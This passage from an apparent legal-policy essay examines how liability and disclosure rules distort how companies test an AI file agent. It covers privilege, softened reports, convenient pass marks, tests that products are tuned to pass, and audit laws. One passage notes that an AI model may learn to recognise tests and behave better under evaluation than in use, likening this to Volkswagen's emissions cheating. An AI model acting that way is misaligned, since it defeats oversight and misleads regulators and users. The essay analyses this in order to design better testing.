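No test: 0.3 × $150,000 = $45,000

The company saves $20,000 on average by not testing, while its customers lose data worth $180,000 on average. Testing would be cheaper for the company if enough customers could prove their claims to recover more than about 36% of the loss.

Neither negligence law nor the development risk defence excuses a company for missing a fault it should have found, but the family has to show that a competent tester would have looked for it. The best sign is a gap between the dangers that staff discussed and the ones they tested, such as a message proposing a test on copied folders and a test plan that leaves it out. The test results alone won't reveal this gap. Williams describes the same difficulty with legal documents drafted by AI, where a reader can look up an invented citation but has to redo the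 research to find a missing one.

It is unclear how often companies avoid tests for this reason. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. Most interviewees thought the worry that fear of disclosure would stop companies from testing their defences before an attack was more theoretical than real, because the tests were so useful. Some lawyers disagreed. The majority view may hold for AI faults that hurt the developer, such as a weakness that hackers could exploit. It is less likely to hold for the file agent, because its faults mostly hurt customers.

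### Tests that move to the legal department

Privilege can protect work done for legal advice, so companies have a reason to let lawyers commission their investigations. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, says it helps if lawyers, preferably outside ones, hire the investigator and if the work differs from ordinary security services.

This advice can affect what gets written down. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report on a breach, and about half told them not to by default. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor, so the reports that exist over-represent breaches at companies with better security.

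The company's own engineers are also worse off. Investigators said that complicated advice was hard to give orally and could be lost when staff left. They also said that technical teams had no document to show managers when requesting funding. Lawyers often insisted on security firms that knew little about the client's network, because an existing relationship could weaken the claim to privilege. The file agent's maker would be doing the same if it asked someone unfamiliar with the agent to explain the deletion and let that person speak only to its lawyers.

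The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common these practices are, and their strongest findings concern investigations after an attack. Tests before a product's release are more like routine security assessments, which courts seldom protect from disclosure. In a 2019 decision about the health insurer Premera, a federal court in Oregon refused to treat the company's earlier technology audits as privileged because they were normal business functions, and putting lawyers in charge of them didn't change that.

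An outsider might notice that a law firm has started signing the contracts for monthly tests, or that the company's list of withheld documents includes routine test reports. Secrecy also limits the company's defence, because it normally can't use a report to prove that it took care while refusing to show that report to the other side. The EU presumption against companies that withhold evidence does less to discourage secrecy here, since it covers only evidence that the company had to disclose.

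Courts may also examine the legal advice itself. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised its researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research in order to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. This was a finding of probable cause, not a final judgment, and Meta calls the discussions routine and appropriate.

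*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California decided in January 2026 that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the Washington ruling. The appeals court saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to a case page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supported Meta, but that does not necessarily mean the court agreed with the judge. The disputes concern research on social media users, not tests of AI agents, but AI developers also employ people to study harms over which their lawyers may have to defend the company.

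### Findings in softer words

A jury may remember one vivid sentence from an engineer better than a table of results. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the guidelines for investigators' reports included "no adjectives, no adverbs". Another had asked a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. Lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, because a client that followed three of nine would leave proof that it had ignored six. A legal guide on JD Supra warns that reports full of technical findings and repair advice look like business documents, which makes them harder to protect.

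Some of this editing improves a report. Several lawyers complained that security firms exaggerated risks to sell more work. "Run 143 deleted 212 pictures, which we could not recover" is better than "catastrophic failure". But a manager who reads only of "an unexpected file-state change in one run" may not realise there is a reason to delay the release.

An expert can detect harmful softening by comparing the report with the test log and earlier drafts. If the figures stay the same but the word "unrecoverable" disappears after the lawyers' review, the edit has removed a fact. A vague report is also poor evidence of care, because a manager who read only about a "file-state change" can't have weighed the loss of photographs. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires test logs as well as signed reports, which makes softening easier to expose.

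### Pass marks that were never in doubt

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds before testing, but largely lets them choose those thresholds. A company can therefore find out how its agent performs and then choose a threshold that the agent meets.

Suppose the file agent's testers make 2,000 informal runs, keep no logs and see three unrecoverable deletions, a rate of 0.15%. They then write a test plan that allows up to two such deletions in 600 runs. If 0.15% is the true rate, they should expect 0.9 deletions, and the agent has about a 94% chance of passing. The records would correctly show that the plan was written before the first official run, even though the test was unlikely from the start to stop the release.

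Informal runs are often necessary, because testers have to check that their equipment works. They become a problem when the pass mark reflects only the results the company has already seen, and not the harm that users could suffer. An outsider can look for computing bills dated before the plan, and for a plan that gives no reason for allowing two deletions. A product that has passed all of its last 40 tests also deserves a closer look. If logs of the informal runs exist, the other side can ask for them. A regulator can also point out that a rate of 2 in 600 would mean about 3,300 lost folders in a million tasks.

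### Products built for the test

Following a harmonised standard can give a company a presumption of conformity, and some US states reward compliance with government standards. This encourages companies to run the tests on the official list and then stop. If the list is public, engineers can also adjust the product to those tests. A sharp drop in performance when someone changes a test slightly is a sign that they have done so. For example, the file agent might make no mistakes in 600 runs with the listed instruction "delete temporary files", but destroy nine folders in 200 runs with "get rid of the junk".

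Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. The car reduced its emissions during the test and released far more on the road. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel models with portable measuring equipment and found nitrogen oxide emissions of roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit. US regulators made the cheating public in September 2015, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

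Volkswagen's emissions fraud was a response to a fixed test that decided whether its cars could go on sale, not to the use of records in court, so it is good evidence about predictable tests but weaker evidence about the effects of disclosure. The fear of disclosure came later. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted, an in-house lawyer told engineers in August 2015 that a litigation hold was coming, and about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees then destroyed documents.

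The comparison with AI agents is also limited because Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made the cars recognise the test, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. A claimant who finds that an agent behaves better in tests than in use has therefore not yet proved fraud. In both cases, testing under less predictable conditions can expose the difference. For example, the EU added on-road emissions tests for new types of car in 2017.

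Developers who stop at the official list also take a legal risk, because compliance alone seldom protects them in court.

### Paperwork that looks like care

Courts often accept procedures as evidence that a company behaved responsibly, so a company may add procedures without learning more about its product. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy that an employer had not discriminated. Under the policy in *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employee was supposed to report harassment first to her supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court still stated that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

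*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) compares the judges' reasoning with the outcomes in the same sample. Employees won at least partly in 43% of the opinions. The researchers' estimates imply that an employee with a 43% chance of winning would have about a 20% chance if the judge accepted one of the employer's procedures without examining it, almost the same as the 19% chance if the judge examined it and found it adequate. The researchers do not claim that the procedures caused employers to win, because a judge may choose the winner first and mention the procedure afterwards.

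This evidence partly applies to AI. Judges deferred most often when they had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives. The risk of an AI agent is also hard to observe, so a certificate or a 900-page test report might impress a court. But an opponent's expert can run the file agent again, which isn't possible with an employer's decision to dismiss someone. The problem is also smaller in strict liability cases, where careful procedures are no defence.

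There is some evidence that compliance programmes do little to prevent misconduct. US sentencing guidelines reduce fines for organisations with effective programmes. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec argued that companies can easily imitate the outward signs of an effective programme. Krawiec found only three large studies of the structures that the guidelines recommend, and none showed that these structures deterred violations. In one, companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated breaches of workplace safety law. The programmes may have been for show, but companies may also have adopted them after getting into trouble.

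Krawiec's evidence applies better to an AI developer's ethics code or management certificate than to its test logs. An ethics code works only if employees change their behaviour, whereas a test can reveal a fault even if the company ran it just to impress a regulator. Even so, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a concern that attempts to make AI systems misbehave are sometimes done for show. Researchers have not agreed on what these exercises should cover or how to assess them, so a company can truthfully report that it ran one without having learned much.

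An outsider can recognise this kind of paperwork by asking what the testing changed. Three million runs on the same 20 practice computers should raise doubts if the company then made no repairs and put no limits on the release. A large archive is also risky for the company, because any unread log may contain the failure that the company later calls unforeseeable.

### Keeping faults from other companies

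Suppose the maker of the file agent discovers that its product deletes pictures from any folder called "temp". Rival agents may have the same fault, but a written warning to their makers would prove what the company knew and when. Sharing a lawyer's report with an outsider can also end its privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often refused to give insurers, regulators or the police any written account of a breach. Opposing lawyers refused one lawyer's request for the technical traces of an attack, which other companies could have used to protect themselves.

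An outsider may suspect this kind of secrecy if victims keep exposing a company's faults, or if the company's public notices describe repairs without explaining what went wrong. Some laws push companies to share more. In the EU, providers of the most powerful AI models must report serious incidents, and a company that doesn't warn its own customers may be liable for the harm that follows. Companies also don't waive privilege by submitting the reports required under a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. A company can even benefit from publishing a fault it has repaired, because its competitors can then no longer argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

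### What is known about AI developers

The argument that AI developers will respond in these ways rests mainly on comparisons with other fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, warns that companies may bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It bases this warning on experience with cyber insurance and the judgment that AI is unlikely to be different.

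It is unclear from the leading developers' public conduct whether the law is changing how they test. Fear of lawsuits evidently didn't stop OpenAI from publishing its report on the Hugging Face breach, or Anthropic from disclosing the incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's evidence, but it gave a commercial reason for doing so. Researchers could investigate by interviewing testers and company lawyers, or by comparing internal test plans from before and after the lawsuits of autumn 2026.

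### Do audit privileges lead to more audits?

If disclosure discourages honest testing, a legislature could make some test results confidential. By the late 1990s, more than 20 US states had tried this with environmental audits. Their audit privilege laws kept companies' self-audits out of legal proceedings, and immunity laws waived penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves.

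*National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) describes a survey of 988 manufacturing plants. Some were in states with environmental audit laws, others in states whose agencies only had policies to encourage audits, and the rest in states with neither.

| State's approach | Plants auditing four years earlier | Plants auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation |
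|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| Audit policy only | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| Neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

None of the differences in auditing between the three groups was statistically significant. Auditing grew by 4 percentage points in the states with a law and by 7 in the states with neither, the opposite of what supporters of the laws had predicted. Plants that did not audit said their most important reason was having few compliance problems, and their second was fear of disclosure. The laws don't seem to have overcome that fear.

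The survey's main weakness is that it measured whether plants carried out audits, not how honest the audits were. Only 41% of the plants approached took part, and the managers reported on their own behaviour. Stoner and Miller worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opposed the laws and paid for the survey but did not design the questions. If the three groups were about equal in size, the survey could also have missed a true difference of several percentage points.

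Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, instead compared the toxic emissions of 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, allowing for lasting differences between industries and states and for changes over time. In their main models, privilege laws reduced emissions by 8.1% to 15.7%, while complete immunity raised them by 4.5% to 11.7%. They argue that privilege encourages companies to look for problems, whereas complete immunity leaves them with too little reason to prevent any. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reaches the same conclusions about both kinds of law.

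These results are encouraging for privilege, but they do not show that it increased auditing, because the data contain no measure of audits. The effects of privilege and immunity are also hard to separate, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege laws, and only four states had privilege alone. Added together, the estimates suggest that emissions would have fallen by only about 4% in a state with both.

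The pollution evidence applies only loosely to AI. Environmental inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney even if the company's audit is secret. If the file agent's test logs were secret, a regulator might have no comparable measurement until families had lost their photographs.

Enforcement may be a better incentive to disclose violations than confidentiality. In 1996, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills, announcing inspections for the following year and offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed. Twelve of them disclosed violations, but the effect of the offer is uncertain because there was no comparison group. An AI regulator could make a similar offer before inspecting developers' test logs.

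### Protected reports in aviation and medicine

American aviation protects people who report mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing them. The aviation regulator can't use these reports to punish the person who sent them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the regulator learns of an unintentional violation in another way, it may still waive the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

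A separate law keeps the official accident board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still use much of the evidence, including investigators' factual reports, maintenance records and the wreckage.

The aviation reporting system would suit individual AI testers better than companies. A pilot reports a personal mistake to an agency that cannot impose penalties, while a developer would be reporting a fault in a product it profits from. A company would also find it harder to stay anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but a description of an unusual failure in one of the most powerful AI models might identify the developer immediately.

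In medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects from disclosure the reports that hospitals and doctors prepare for specialist patient safety organisations. The protection does not cover a patient's medical records or information that exists separately from the reporting system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep.

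A similar law for AI could protect an engineer's analysis of why the file agent failed, but not the test log or the runtime log. Companies would then have an incentive to put as much as possible into protected records, so the law would have to list the records that it never protects.

### Tests and records that companies can't avoid

Confidentiality does little when a company would rather not know what testing would show. The other remedies take some of the choices about testing and record-keeping away from the company.

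| Remedy | Distortion it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests | Avoiding tests for expensive faults | Companies may design products for the test |
| Outside evaluators | Softened findings and convenient thresholds | Evaluators may depend on the company for access |
| Safe harbour for good-faith testing by outsiders | Faults that the company doesn't look for or share | Outsiders may not be able to test unreleased products |
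| Penalties for missing records | Deleting or withholding logs | A company may avoid creating the log at all |
| Immunity in exchange for audits | Secrecy caused by fear of lawsuits | Victims may lose compensation and companies may take less care |

The Volkswagen case suggests that a mandatory test should be partly unpredictable. A regulator could publish the harm the file agent must avoid, such as permanently deleting photographs, but keep the exact folders and instructions secret and change them each year.

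*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and argues that developers will largely have to accept the legal risks this creates. Confidentiality agreements can reduce those risks, and the company and the evaluators can agree in advance what to do if the law compels disclosure. But a private agreement doesn't override a subpoena, so the evaluators' notes may still reach a court. The assessments would also need many skilled people, some of whom might have to give up other evaluation work.

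A safe harbour could let independent researchers look for faults without the company's cooperation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an open letter from March 2024 in which more than 350 AI researchers and advocates asked for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protecting researchers from lawsuits and the loss of their accounts, as long as they disclose faults responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. A researcher might then test the file agent on copied folders even if its maker preferred not to run that test. The safe harbour would protect only the researcher, so the family would keep its claim against the maker.

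Penalties for missing records need to be matched by a duty to create those records. Otherwise, a company that keeps incomplete logs may do worse in court than one that keeps none. The AI Act imposes such duties for high-risk systems but not for the file agent. A short list of compulsory records, such as deletion commands, user approvals and software versions, would reduce the advantage of keeping no records and be easier to enforce than a general instruction to document everything.

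### What injured people could lose

The main argument against protection is that it can hide evidence that injured people need. If the report on the failed run were secret, the Californian family might be unable to prove that the company knew of the danger, and could lose its claim for punitive damages. In the EU, the company might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault while a protected report in its files proved the opposite. A privilege law should at least prevent a company from claiming ignorance when its protected records disprove that claim.

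Immunity would take even more from the family. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity in exchange for measures such as audits and transparency, and with no-fault compensation for harm from AI agents. Immunity might make companies more open, but victims who could not sue would need another source of money. A no-fault fund could pay the family without proof of what the company knew. But if companies' payments into the fund did not depend on their behavior, the fund would give them little reason to make safer agents.

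*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against giving companies blanket immunity from lawsuits in exchange for certification. The evidence on compliance programmes supports that warning, since immunity would give companies even more reason to acquire certificates.

For cybersecurity, Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the investigation of an incident whether or not lawyers take part, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Under a similar rule, the file agent's maker would have to hand over its test logs, the runtime log, the software version and the signoff document. Its engineers could then discuss the cause of the accident frankly, without expecting their conversation to be used in court. But the family would lose access to the engineers' candid explanation, which a jury may understand much more easily than the logs, and might have to pay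 an expert to work it out again.
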